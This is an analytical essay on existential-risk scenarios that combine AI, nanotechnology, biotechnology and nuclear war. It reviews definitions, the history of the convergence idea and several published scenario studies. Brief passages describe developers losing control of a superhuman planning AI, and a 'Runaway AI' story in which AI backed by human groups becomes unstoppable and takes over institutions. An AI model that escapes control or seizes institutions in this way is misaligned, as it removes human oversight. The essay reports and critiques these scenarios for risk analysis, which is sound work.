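# Combined catastrophe scenarios: AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear weapons in existential risk analysis

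## What is a combined catastrophe scenario?

A combined catastrophe scenario describes how two or more dangerous technologies or events could contribute to the same global disaster. For example, an AI system might use an engineered pathogen, or a pandemic might follow a nuclear war. Most research on the worst disasters deals with single causes. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the American research institute RAND prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, has separate chapters on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. More recent work has begun to look at how risks are connected. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, is about how AI changes the way biological, cyber and nuclear risks interact.

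### Risks and scenarios

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect (one person, a locality, everyone) and by whether the victims can recover. He used "existential" only for dangers that are both global and terminal. By his definition, a collapse would be an existential catastrophe if people survived it but never rebuilt.

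A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, from which humanity might recover. Researchers have not agreed on how serious the harm must be. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths amounting to a tenth of the world's population. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues also use a tenth as a rough threshold in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025). That is about 800 million people today, roughly eighty times the lower death toll, so the choice of threshold can determine whether a disaster counts as a global catastrophe.

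The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* uses a different definition, limiting existential risk to human extinction and treating a collapse without recovery as a global catastrophic risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats acting together, so whether a combined scenario counts as existential will often depend on whether the definition includes permanent collapse.

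A scenario describes a course of events in which someone's actions lead to harm on a global scale. The writer of a scenario claims only that the steps could follow one another, while a forecaster claims that an event will happen or gives it a probability. RAND researchers set out to identify scenarios, including very unlikely ones, and separately to estimate likelihoods where they credibly could.

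A scenario is useful because it lays out the steps that lead to a disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that people mostly state the risk of extinction from AI in vague terms, without describing how present systems would lead to it. When a writer lays out the steps, a critic can dispute one and grant the others instead of having to accept or reject the whole warning.

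### Four technologies at different stages

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2023 count of about 12,512 nuclear warheads worldwide, including 5,889 held by Russia and 5,244 by the United States, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. A nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe mainly by changing the climate. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and crops would fail, an effect scientists call nuclear winter. Researchers disagree about how severe it would be. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan, but Reisner and colleagues had earlier predicted less soot and milder results.

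Engineered pathogens are an emerging danger because they could be worse than those in nature, and because falling costs and skill requirements could bring them within reach of small groups. By comparison, the influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic that would be the primary cause of human extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Data will not resolve this disagreement soon, since RAND found little evidence for assessing pandemics that begin with a laboratory accident or deliberate engineering.

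Advanced AI is also emerging, but RAND notes that it has no physical effect of its own and does harm through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a human decision. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes to catastrophe. First, humans could use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI could contribute to military escalation. Second, AI could speed up other sciences, including biology, faster than people learn to govern the results. Third, developers could lose control of a system that plans better than any human. The first two are themselves combined scenarios. RAND was dismissive of loss of control in 2024, seeing no compelling evidence that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, but the field has moved quickly since. AI researchers were less sure even then. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least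 a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad.

Molecular manufacturing is the hypothetical use of machines that place molecules precisely to build products, including weapons. Any scenario that includes it depends on someone first inventing those machines, which have little to do with the coatings and materials that companies now sell as nanotechnology. Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden ends for humanity, ordered roughly by probability, put the deliberate misuse of molecular manufacturing first, ahead of both nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He thought that destructive self-replicating devices would be easier to develop than a defence against them, and he cited an argument that rival states with the technology would have strong incentives to race and to strike first. More than two decades later, ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions the technology in passing as theorised and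 undeveloped, and RAND does not include it among its six hazards.

### Five ways for causes to combine

An enabling link exists when progress in one technology makes another easier to develop or misuse. For example, if AI tools reduce the expertise a small group needs for dangerous biological work, a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen becomes more likely, even before any harm has occurred. RAND likens AI's effect on other risks to petrol on a fire. The idea of NBIC convergence also relies on enabling links, but between whole fields. It claims that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science speed one another up and merge.

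In a triggering link, a disaster that actually occurs raises the probability of another, as when a nuclear war wrecks hospitals and water supplies and an epidemic breaks out among the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a cascade of global warming, ocean acidification, oxygen loss and methane releases at the end of the Permian period. This precedent is good evidence that such chains can occur, but poor evidence of how one would unfold today, because some interactions in past mass extinctions took thousands of years and no society was there to interrupt them or make them worse.

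Disasters can also coincide by chance. For example, a laboratory leak might start a pandemic in the same year that an unrelated nuclear exchange on another continent ruins harvests. Neither event would make the other more likely, but hungry people die more readily of disease, so the combined death toll would be higher than the sum of the two separate tolls. Arnscheidt and colleagues class the extra harm as amplification, which they define as any process that makes a catastrophe much larger than the direct impact of the hazard. Similarly, the asteroid that ended the Cretaceous struck a planet already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. But rare, independent events seldom overlap, so a scenario that relies on coincidence is weak unless at least one of the disasters lasts for years, as volcanic eruptions and nuclear winters can.

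Two disasters that arrive close together may look like a coincidence even though a single condition raised the risk of both. War between great powers, the obvious candidate for such a condition, could lead governments to put nuclear forces on alert, revive biological weapons programmes and rush poorly tested AI into service within the same few months. *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024), from the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), explains the present run of global crises this way. It traces them to shared roots in the rapid social and economic development since the mid-twentieth century, rather than to a coincidental "perfect storm". The difference matters for prevention because avoiding the war lowers all three risks at once, whereas hazards that coincide by chance have to be reduced separately.

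Finally, one catastrophe can make it harder to prevent or recover from the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so weakened by nuclear war that it lacks the resources to divert an asteroid. This is not a triggering link, because the war removes the defence without making the asteroid more likely to come. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term latent risk for risk that lies dormant until conditions change, and they describe what could happen after a global collapse, though they admit this is speculation. Survivors might fail to industrialise again because earlier generations had burnt most of the easily reached fossil fuel. Small, scattered populations might shrink below the size at which people can still cooperate well enough to survive. On the other hand, ruined cities would be a richer source of metal than nature has ever been.

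A single scenario can contain several of these connections. AI might make a pathogen easier to produce (an enabling link), a great-power war might prompt both its release and a nuclear exchange (a common cause), and the war's destruction might leave nobody able to contain the outbreak (lost capacity to recover). Each added connection must also be established, and the connections are the least understood part of the scenario. RAND says that assessments of the indirect pathways from the hazards it studied to the end of civilisation deserve low confidence.

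### Two senses of "all-cause"

In medicine, all-cause mortality means deaths from any cause. Writers on catastrophe have no settled meaning for "all-cause", which could describe a scenario or a total. An all-cause scenario is a single story in which every technology on the planner's list contributes to the catastrophe. An all-cause total is the probability of a catastrophe from any cause or combination of causes.

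The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report expert estimates of the total, or "cumulative", global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, alongside analyses of the most concerning specific threats. Some scholars had already estimated totals. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and a 2008 survey of experts put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reports both figures, stresses that they are subjective and contain some guesswork. RAND's findings suggest that guesswork is hard to avoid, because only two of its six hazards, asteroid or comet impacts and supervolcanoes, had enough evidence for a reliable assessment.

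Even a reliable estimate of total risk is little help in judging combined scenarios. Most of Ord's one in six comes from his one in ten for AI that does not share human goals, so the total can be high even if every combined scenario is negligible. The all-cause scenario makes up at most a small fraction of the total because it requires every listed technology to play a part, and some lists include molecular manufacturing, which does not yet exist. Citing "one in six" to support a story in which AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear weapons all act together confuses the total risk with the risk of that one scenario.

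### How many combinations there are

Four technologies can be combined into 11 groups of two or more. If order also matters, each group of two has 2 possible sequences, each group of three has 6, and the group of four has 24.

| Technologies involved | Groups | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 11 | 60 |

The order of events often matters. A scenario in which an AI system helps someone make a pathogen is different from one in which a pandemic drives governments to hand decisions over to AI.

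These 60 sequences don't specify how the technologies connect. An enabling link, a triggering link and a loss of recovery capacity each run in a definite direction, so each gives 12 outlines across the six pairs of technologies. Coincidence and common cause have no direction and give 6 each. That makes 48 outlines for pairs alone, without specifying an actor, a place or a year. A longer list of hazards increases the number of combinations further, and the six on RAND's list give 57 groups and 1,950 sequences.

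No planner can write a scenario for every combination, so planners need a reason to choose some over others. The Federation of American Scientists drew on meetings about AI and biosecurity, AI and cyber operations, AI and nuclear risk, and AI in the military. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) combines AI with climate change, synthetic biology and financial markets in scenarios that extend to 2075. There is a case for including AI every time, as both do, because it can amplify so many other risks. But a planner who considers only pairs that include AI covers three of the six possible pairs among the four technologies, and misses a nuclear war that ends in an epidemic. Evidence that a particular link is real would be a good reason to choose a combination, as would the prospect that somebody could break the link, but the number of technologies involved is a poor reason by itself.

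## How did converging technologies come to be seen as a joint danger?

Writers began to treat AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology as one problem in the 1980s. The fear of runaway machines is much older. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of research on machines that copy themselves, lists authors who voiced it in every decade from the 1910s onwards. But in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler explained how such machines might come about, with each technology helping to produce the next.

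### Drexler's loop

Drexler started from the molecular machines inside living cells. Ribosomes build proteins from instructions stored in RNA, which proves that molecular machines can be programmed to make complex molecules. He expected engineers to learn first to design proteins, and then to use them as motors and bearings in robot arms small enough to handle single molecules. With these arms they could build assemblers, machines able to make almost anything, including more assemblers. In his plan, nanotechnology would grow directly out of genetic engineering.

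AI had two roles in the plan. Molecule-sized parts would allow far more powerful computers, and in his foreword to the book the AI researcher Marvin Minsky imagined intelligent machines with trillions of tiny processors. Computers able to do engineering would then design better molecular machines, faster than human engineers could. These are all enabling links, and the last two form a loop in which nanotechnology and AI speed each other up.

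In the book's best-known warning, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Readers came to call this disaster grey goo. It is a single-cause scenario because replicators alone could bring it about, even if three technologies contributed to the first replicator. The comparison with nuclear weapons also dates from this early period. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes molecular "engines of destruction" that could devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war.

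### Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in 2000, brought the three technologies to a far larger public. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read Drexler in the 1980s and come away optimistic, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when one of them told him that electronic components the size of single molecules had become practical. His essay contrasts genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

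| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| What a user needs | Rare materials and protected information, or large-scale facilities | Knowledge |
| Who develops them | Mostly governments, for military ends | Mostly companies, for profit |
| How the harm grows | A bomb explodes once | One organism or device can become many |
| How easily inspectors can monitor them | Nuclear work divides fairly well into military and civilian, and tests release measurable radioactivity | Military and commercial work overlap |

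Biology doesn't fit this table well. Pathogens replicate naturally, so twentieth-century biological weapons already had self-replication, the property Joy feared most in twenty-first-century technologies. He was also too quick to say that knowledge alone would be enough, since people who work with living organisms still need laboratories, materials and practice.

Joy linked genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but he never described a disaster in which they act together. He expected nanotechnology to enable robotics, because molecular electronics would let computers keep improving for another 30 years. By 2030 they would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for intelligent robots. He also saw a common cause of danger in an arms race over all three technologies, which he thought was perhaps the greatest risk. The feature he stressed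 most was self-replication, but sharing that ability does not in itself make the technologies more dangerous together.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He had no faith in defences, and objected that the active shield of nanomachines Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons, and the international convention of 1972 that followed, as a precedent for giving up a technology. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020.

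### How a promise became a warning

Two years after Joy's essay, a report for the US government was much more optimistic about nearly the same fields. In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation collected papers from a workshop on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, the four fields of NBIC convergence. They thought a concentrated effort could unify science "based on the unity of nature". Cells, circuits and nerves all consist of atoms and molecules, so tools for working at that scale should be useful in every field.

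In the report, which was not a risk study, Roco and Bainbridge promised better human abilities, higher productivity and a better quality of life. One passage predicts that within half a century intelligent machines might create enough wealth to feed, house and educate everyone. National security was a major theme of the workshop, so the participants considered military uses, but they saw them as benefits. *Carried Away with Convergence*, in The New Atlantis, compared the report's tone to a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000. The technology news site CNET mentioned critics who feared that very intelligent robots or genetically modified organisms would do more harm than good.

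The promise was easy to turn into a warning. If each field speeds up the others, the means of misuse also improve faster, and regulators who watch one field at a time will fall behind in all of them. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, made this kind of argument in *The Big Down* (2003). It renamed the four fields bits, atoms, neurons and genes, whose initials spell BANG. The group worried more about "green goo", meaning engineered living things that escape control, than about Drexler's "grey goo", and it asked governments for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its concerns went well beyond extinction, to untested particles in consumer goods and the power that a few companies would gain over the basic materials of life and industry.

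Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose conversation in a hotel bar had first alarmed Joy, gave an optimistic reply in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He kept Joy's grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but expected nanotechnology to stop engineered viruses and advanced AI to stop hostile nanotechnology. He conceded that nothing would give absolute protection against advanced AI. His optimistic forecast is therefore also a combined scenario, in which the technologies must arrive in the right order and the AI must be friendly.

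In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) cite Kurzweil for the claim that the NBIC technologies double in capability about every two years. They assume that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows exponentially as equipment gets cheaper, and that each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in any year. In their table, the cumulative probability of a catastrophe rises from 1.4 per cent in year 10 to 98.7 per cent in year 20.

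Part of that jump comes from a simplification in the formula, which treats everyone with access in year 20 as if they had had it since year 0. If people are counted only from the year they gain access, the figure for year 20 falls below one half. Near-certainty is only delayed by four or five years, so the conclusion still depends on whether the exponential growth continues. Convergence itself plays a surprisingly small part in the model. It makes fast growth plausible, but the equations treat each danger separately. Shovelain and Turchin say that the fields speed one another's progress, for example when biotechnology supplies folded DNA for nanotechnology, but they admit to leaving out interactions between the risks.

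Some people worked on both the promise of converging technologies and their dangers. Bruce Tonn, for example, contributed a chapter on social science to the later NBIC volume that Bainbridge and Roco introduced in *Progressive Convergence*, and he went on to co-write scenarios of human extinction.

### Nordmann's objection and the replies

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thought that much of this literature relied on a sleight of hand. A writer begins a sentence with a possibility, for example that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years, and ends it by demanding that society prepare now. By then the reader has stopped asking whether the first half is true. Nordmann's main target was speculation about enhanced human beings, but he blamed its alarmed opponents as much as its enthusiasts, since both assumed enhancement was coming. *Against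 nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, finds the same fault in arguments that begin "if molecular nanotechnology is possible".

Nordmann had several reasons for resisting such arguments. Ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less for technologies that already exist. A device may be consistent with the laws of nature and still be beyond anything humans can build. Uncertainty about whether something will happen is also no reason to expect it. Nordmann accused Bostrom of this mistake for arguing that people should consider the arrival of human-level AI because nobody could safely assume it would not exist in 2050. With global warming, by contrast, the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and only then looked for ways to slow it.

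Growth curves like Kurzweil's drew particular criticism. The draft minutes of one workshop noted that computer interfaces for paralysed patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and suggested that they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out letters by concentration to communicating thoughts. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants missed the forecast but came closer to it than Nordmann's dismissal suggested. He was right that they would not read thoughts, since they decode signals for moving the muscles of speech.

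Defenders of speculation answer that foresight is most useful before the technology exists. According to a review of *Engines of Creation* by Foresight International, Drexler argues that competition drives innovation, that the chance of a fatal error grows with the pace, and that people must get better at foresight because nobody can slow the pace. Joy pointed to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear arms control since 1957, and judged that they had started about 15 years too late. Another defense, based on cost-benefit reasoning, is that preparing for a very unlikely event can be worthwhile if the event would be bad enough. Diane Michelfelder (2011) adds in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* that speculation can bring out values, ways of framing an issue and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

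In *Explorative nanophilosophy*, Armin Grunwald quotes the charge that most of nanoethics had become "too futuristic" and neglected smaller developments that matter more ethically. He notes that if the charge is true, large parts of the field are misguided.

The defenders are right that early thinking can be worth the effort, but they don't say which hypothetical technologies deserve it. The severity of the imagined harm can't settle this, because a writer can link almost any invention to human extinction. Events since 2007 have only partly supported Nordmann. Human-level AI by 2050 no longer looks like an incredible future, while molecular manufacturing still does, even though the earliest date in the range he quoted is 2027. His objection applied equally to both. They differ in how much progress has been made on the intermediate steps, which observers can check as they go.

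The objection applies especially to joint scenarios because they contain several ifs at once. In his foreword to Drexler's book, Minsky had already compared looking far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". He advised supporting each important step in several different ways before starting on the next.

### What became of the assembler

Drexler's first step has largely happened. Drexler reported in 1986 that the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and that some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work, and David Baker received the other half for computational protein design. Researchers now use AI to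 design new proteins that fold as planned and bind to chosen targets, so computing now enables molecular design, as Drexler had hoped it would.

DNA nanostructures also exist. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed that short strands of DNA can fold a long strand into a chosen flat shape, a technique he called DNA origami, and other laboratories have since made boxes, hinges and simple moving arms. But the pieces drift in liquid until they stick where they fit, as Drexler said the parts of a virus do, and no machine puts them in place.

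A general-purpose assembler would have to do that for a wide range of materials, with very few errors and fast enough to make useful quantities. Researchers at IBM showed in 1989 that individual atoms can be placed, by spelling out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms, but working one atom at a time is impractical for manufacturing anything of visible size. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat for the work, and Drexler answered that Smalley was attacking a design he had never proposed. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*.

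That is still roughly the position. In 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh described molecular manufacturing as undeveloped. The advances in protein design in 2025 and 2026 are impressive, but they concern molecules that cells produce and that mostly work in water. They don't show that assemblers are near, because protein design was the first step on Drexler's path and assemblers were the last.

Advocates of molecular manufacturing have meanwhile changed the design. In *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute acknowledges that later analysis by Drexler and others found microscopic replicating assemblers to be far from the most efficient method. It instead describes a desktop nanofactory, a machine of ordinary size with molecular machinery inside, and cites a 2004 comparison by Chris Phoenix and Drexler of nanofactories with small self-replicating machines. A desktop factory is much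 less likely than a microscopic replicator to escape into the wild and consume the biosphere. Its owner could still use it to make weapons, so the change weakens the case for worrying about grey goo but not about deliberate misuse, the danger Bostrom had ranked first.

### Why nanotechnology faded from the lists

Writers who leave nanotechnology off their lists of hazards, as RAND did, seldom explain why, but Shovelain and Turchin do. They concentrate on biotechnology and AI because they consider other exponential technologies, including nanotechnology, "relatively weak" by comparison for now. Turchin has also written about catastrophes with many causes, so a narrow view of risk is unlikely to explain the choice.

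Two further reasons seem likely, though both are inferences. Advocates themselves abandoned the free-living replicator, and with it the accident scenario that had made nanotechnology famous. The parts of molecular engineering that succeeded are also now known by other names. A harmful protein designed with AI would be listed today as a biotechnology risk, so some of what Drexler feared may still be on risk lists under a different heading.

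None of this proves that an assembler is impossible. AI might one day do enough research to produce one, and a planner could bring nanotechnology back into a scenario for that reason. But nanotechnology would then depend on AI, so the planner could not count it as an independent danger when adding up the risks.

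## How have planners built scenarios with several causes?

A planner who combines several dangers in one scenario has to decide how it starts, which dangers to include, in what order they occur and how it ends. Planners have done this in very different ways. Some chose the ending first and worked out a chain of events that could lead to it. Turchin collected every danger he could find and sorted them into a table. Two researchers in a Stanford University project wrote five separate stories, turned them into growth curves and then combined them.

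### Chains that end in extinction

*A Singular Chain of Events*, by Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor, appeared in a 2009 special issue of the journal *Futures* on human extinction. Its scenario has three blocks of events. First, disasters kill a large part of humanity within a few years. Civilisation and its technology then regress, and the population shrinks further. Finally, global environmental changes overtake the survivors, who are no longer prepared to handle them. The last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000.

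Tonn and MacGregor needed several causes because killing everyone is difficult. A disaster that killed 99 of every 100 people would still leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. Something else has to kill the survivors, and the middle block makes that possible. An environmental change that an industrial society could survive might kill people who farm with hand tools. This is the loss of the capacity to recover described earlier, but spread over centuries.

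The middle block is also the hardest to believe. Almost a thousand years pass between the paper's publication and the last death, and the survivors must fail to rebuild for most of that time, despite having metal from ruined cities and some memory of what their ancestors could do. People invented both the steam engine and the telescope within the last thousand years, so a millennium is long enough to develop such technology. Tonn and MacGregor need a reason why the survivors would not rebuild, such as the exhausted fossil fuels and scattered populations that Arnscheidt and colleagues discuss.

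Carpenter and Bishop's *The seventh mass extinction*, in the same issue, also combines several causes. Warming comes first, then engineered organisms, and then an impact from space. The impact is unrelated to the earlier events, so the scenario depends on a coincidence unless humanity stays weak for a very long time. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, so the chance of one in any given millennium is about 0.2 per cent. Smaller impacts are more frequent, and one might be enough to wipe out a weakened humanity.

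In both scenarios, human activity shrinks or weakens the population, and then an environmental change or an asteroid impact, rather than technology, kills the survivors. This sequence makes sense if one doubts, as ÓhÉigeartaigh does, that even several threats together would kill everyone.

Lopes and colleagues contributed a framework for extinction scenarios to the issue. A framework has the advantage over a finished story of leaving the choice of events open to argument. A planner who works backwards from extinction has little reason to look for steps that lead away from it. Every block of *A Singular Chain of Events* makes things worse. That is reasonable in an exercise meant to show that extinction is possible, but it is not evidence that disasters tend to follow one another in this way, because a story with a recovery in the middle would not have met the brief.

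### Turchin's table of dangers

Turchin wanted a complete list of dangers before he settled on any scenario. In 2008, while working on *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008), a book about the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century, he asked a family friend who was a geologist to look at it. The friend told him about an unbuilt device for reaching deep into the Earth, which Turchin thought could become a cheap doomsday weapon. He was struck more by how easily he had heard of the device than by the device itself. He reasoned that if someone outside the field knew of a new way to destroy humanity, and hardly recognised it as one, scientists in other fields might know of many more.

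He later listed about a hundred dangers, not all of which he took seriously, and arranged them in something like a periodic table, with the basic mechanism of each danger on one axis and the historical epoch in which it could occur on the other. He graded each entry as main, possible or hypothetical. He based the epochs on Kurzweil's model of exponential growth, in which extremely powerful technologies arrive around the middle of this century. If Kurzweil's dates are wrong, many of the entries are in the wrong epoch.

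Turchin hoped that the arrangement would help him predict new dangers, as gaps in the real periodic table led chemists to new elements. The comparison is weak. Chemists could fill their gaps because the properties of elements recur in a regular natural pattern, whereas Turchin chose both of his axes. An empty cell in his table might point to an overlooked danger, or it might just mean that the mechanism and the epoch are unrelated.

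He had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier map of ways to prevent extinction, but he offered none for this one because he did not want to encourage people to be too creative. He asked readers to send him dangerous ideas privately, or to say only that they had one. Anyone who compiles combined scenarios faces the same problem, since a list of unnoticed combinations could interest people who want to cause a catastrophe.

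The table also gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050. When a reader asked where they came from, Turchin answered that the digits were "more or less arbitrary". He had chosen them to show that the risks were high and growing, and to make the total about 50 per cent, which he thought was in line with other writers. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave 50 per cent over 100 years, and the philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate he remembered as 30 per cent over 200 years. Leslie's estimate was actually for five centuries. Spread evenly, that is about 7 per cent a century, a seventh of Rees's figure, so the two estimates Turchin cited did not agree.

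Fixing the total first makes the individual probabilities nearly meaningless. If they must add up to 50 per cent, adding a danger to the list lowers the others, even though nothing about those dangers has changed. Turchin defended the practice by saying that probability has a different meaning for an event that can happen only once and that nobody will be left to observe. On his view, the numbers express how much one would bet on one scenario relative to another. Such numbers could still help set priorities, but their sum is not the chance of extinction.

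Combined scenarios do not fit naturally in the table, because each cell holds one danger with one mechanism in one epoch. Turchin came closest to a combination in his reply to a critic, who complained that he had mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation and with things that merely sound bad. The critic wrote that running out of resources cannot kill everyone and that fascism is not an existential risk. Turchin replied that a collapse or a dangerous ideology makes extinction more likely, and he proposed moving such items to a separate line for "second level risks".

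This is a good distinction, and it is close to the idea of a common cause. A planner would still need to specify which of the hundred dangers each second-level risk makes worse, and by how much. For example, a collapse might make a later pandemic deadlier but a dangerous AI much less likely, since survivors without electricity could not build one.

### Five stories for 2075

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Trond Arne Undheim and T. Ahmad asked how many major hazards would have to strike at about the same time to put humanity on a path towards extinction. They expected that two or more would drastically raise the odds, but that an existential catastrophe would take a great many and so be exceedingly rare. To find out, they combined written stories with a numerical model. They had noticed that scenario planners usually deliver only the stories, which leaves readers wondering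 whether any numbers support them.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* presents five stories from a larger project as material for a survey of experts, practitioners and activists. Its reason is that people who study each risk separately miss the destructive paths that open up when one risk triggers others.

- In *Growth and Collapse*, nearly 30 years of rapid technological and economic growth exhaust the world's resources and set nations against each other. A devastating blast involving a new energy technology then starts a global contraction that ends in extinction.
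- In *Climate Cataclysm*, famine, extreme weather, war and disease feed on one another from the 2050s. Only a fifth of the 2025 population is left by 2075, and humanity has a few decades to go.
- In *Runaway AI*, AI systems change abruptly around 2050, after the world's leading supercomputers acquire quantum processors. Groups of people who share the AIs' aims finance them and make them unstoppable.
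- In *Synthetic Biology Unleashed in the Wild*, engineered compounds escape from a Swiss laboratory and later from one in Florida. They interfere with photosynthesis and contaminate drinking water.
- In *World War*, a regional war that begins in 2055 leads to a nuclear exchange, nuclear winter, financial collapse and revolutions.

Undheim and Ahmad picked these five because experts and the public already regard them as the most significant risks. That makes sense for a survey, since respondents should recognise the subject, but it is a poor basis for studying combinations, because two well-known risks may have little to do with each other.

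Undheim and Ahmad also say they built each story around one disruptive force, but none of the five has a single cause. The climate story includes war and disease, the AI story depends on human backers, and the war story includes a financial crash and disinformation. They even describe *Growth and Collapse* as effectively a cascading scenario. So when they compare single shocks with combinations, they are comparing groups of events with larger groups.

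### From stories to growth rates

Undheim and Ahmad chose 19 published indicators to turn the stories into numbers. They had wanted 64, but the data were too poor. Five indicators cover science and technology, four cover governance, four the economy, three society, and three the environment and health. Some are obvious choices, such as world economic output, carbon dioxide and the number of armed conflicts. Others are rather indirect. The share of obese adults represents health security, and the growth of the undersea cable network is one of the measures of technology.

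The planners extended each indicator's historical trend to 2075, often from only 10 to 50 years of data. They then expressed every event as a change in the annual growth rate. A "high" shock changes the rate by 50 per cent, a "medium" shock by 30 per cent and a "low" one by no more than 10 per cent.

| Story | Main events | Change in growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Collapse | Fusion boom from 2030, contraction from 2050 | Up 50% to 2050, then down 50%, worst in the first 5 to 7 years |
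| Climate Cataclysm | Warming of 2 to 4 degrees, drought that destroys half of food production in 2055 | Down 30% from 2040 to 2075, and down 50% in 2055 |
| Runaway AI | AI allied with elites takes over institutions after 2050 | Up 50% for most indicators, down 50% for social ones |
| Synthetic Biology | Two laboratory leaks, a food crisis, a late pandemic | Technology up 30%, most others down 50%, economy not reduced |
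| World War | War from 2055, nuclear winter | Down 50%, with an 80% fall in output by 2070 |

World output has grown by about 3.5 per cent a year since the 1960s, and a high negative shock halves that growth rate to 1.75 per cent. Undheim and Ahmad confirm that in most cases a negative shock slows growth rather than shrinking the economy. Taken literally, this means the world economy would still grow in the year in which drought destroys half of the world's food, although they describe the effect on output in that story as drastic.

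They based the pace of recovery on the Great Depression, when output in the United States fell by nearly 30 per cent. They assumed that a shock's effects last about a decade and are most severe in the first five to seven years. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that the modelled world recovers from every single shock within 25 years. A different precedent could have given a different result. Nobody knows whether a world that had lost half its food supply would recover as quickly as an economy that had lost many of its banks.

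The original version of *Growth and Collapse* has its energy catastrophe in 2071, four years before the model ends. The planners brought the downturn forward to 2050 to see the economy fall and possibly recover. This is reasonable in an exploratory model, but any recovery is then part of a different scenario from the one in the narrative.

The boom before the collapse is also odd. It assumes that fusion power multiplies energy output a thousandfold by 2050, which would require growth of about 41 per cent a year from 2030, compared with a long-run average of 2 per cent. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If the figure refers to the world's total energy use, the waste heat alone would warm the planet roughly ten times as strongly as all of today's man-made greenhouse gases, a climate catastrophe that the scenario leaves out of its cascading risks.

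The war scenario has the most severe single shock and the strangest recovery. By 2070 mass starvation has cut output by 80 per cent from its 2025 level, but by 2075 output has barely returned to that level. If output falls to a fifth, it would have to grow fivefold in five years, or about 38 per cent a year. In the narrative, governments collapse across the industrialised world and severe stagflation sets in during those same years. This scenario is one of the five cases used to support the claim that the world recovers from single catastrophes.

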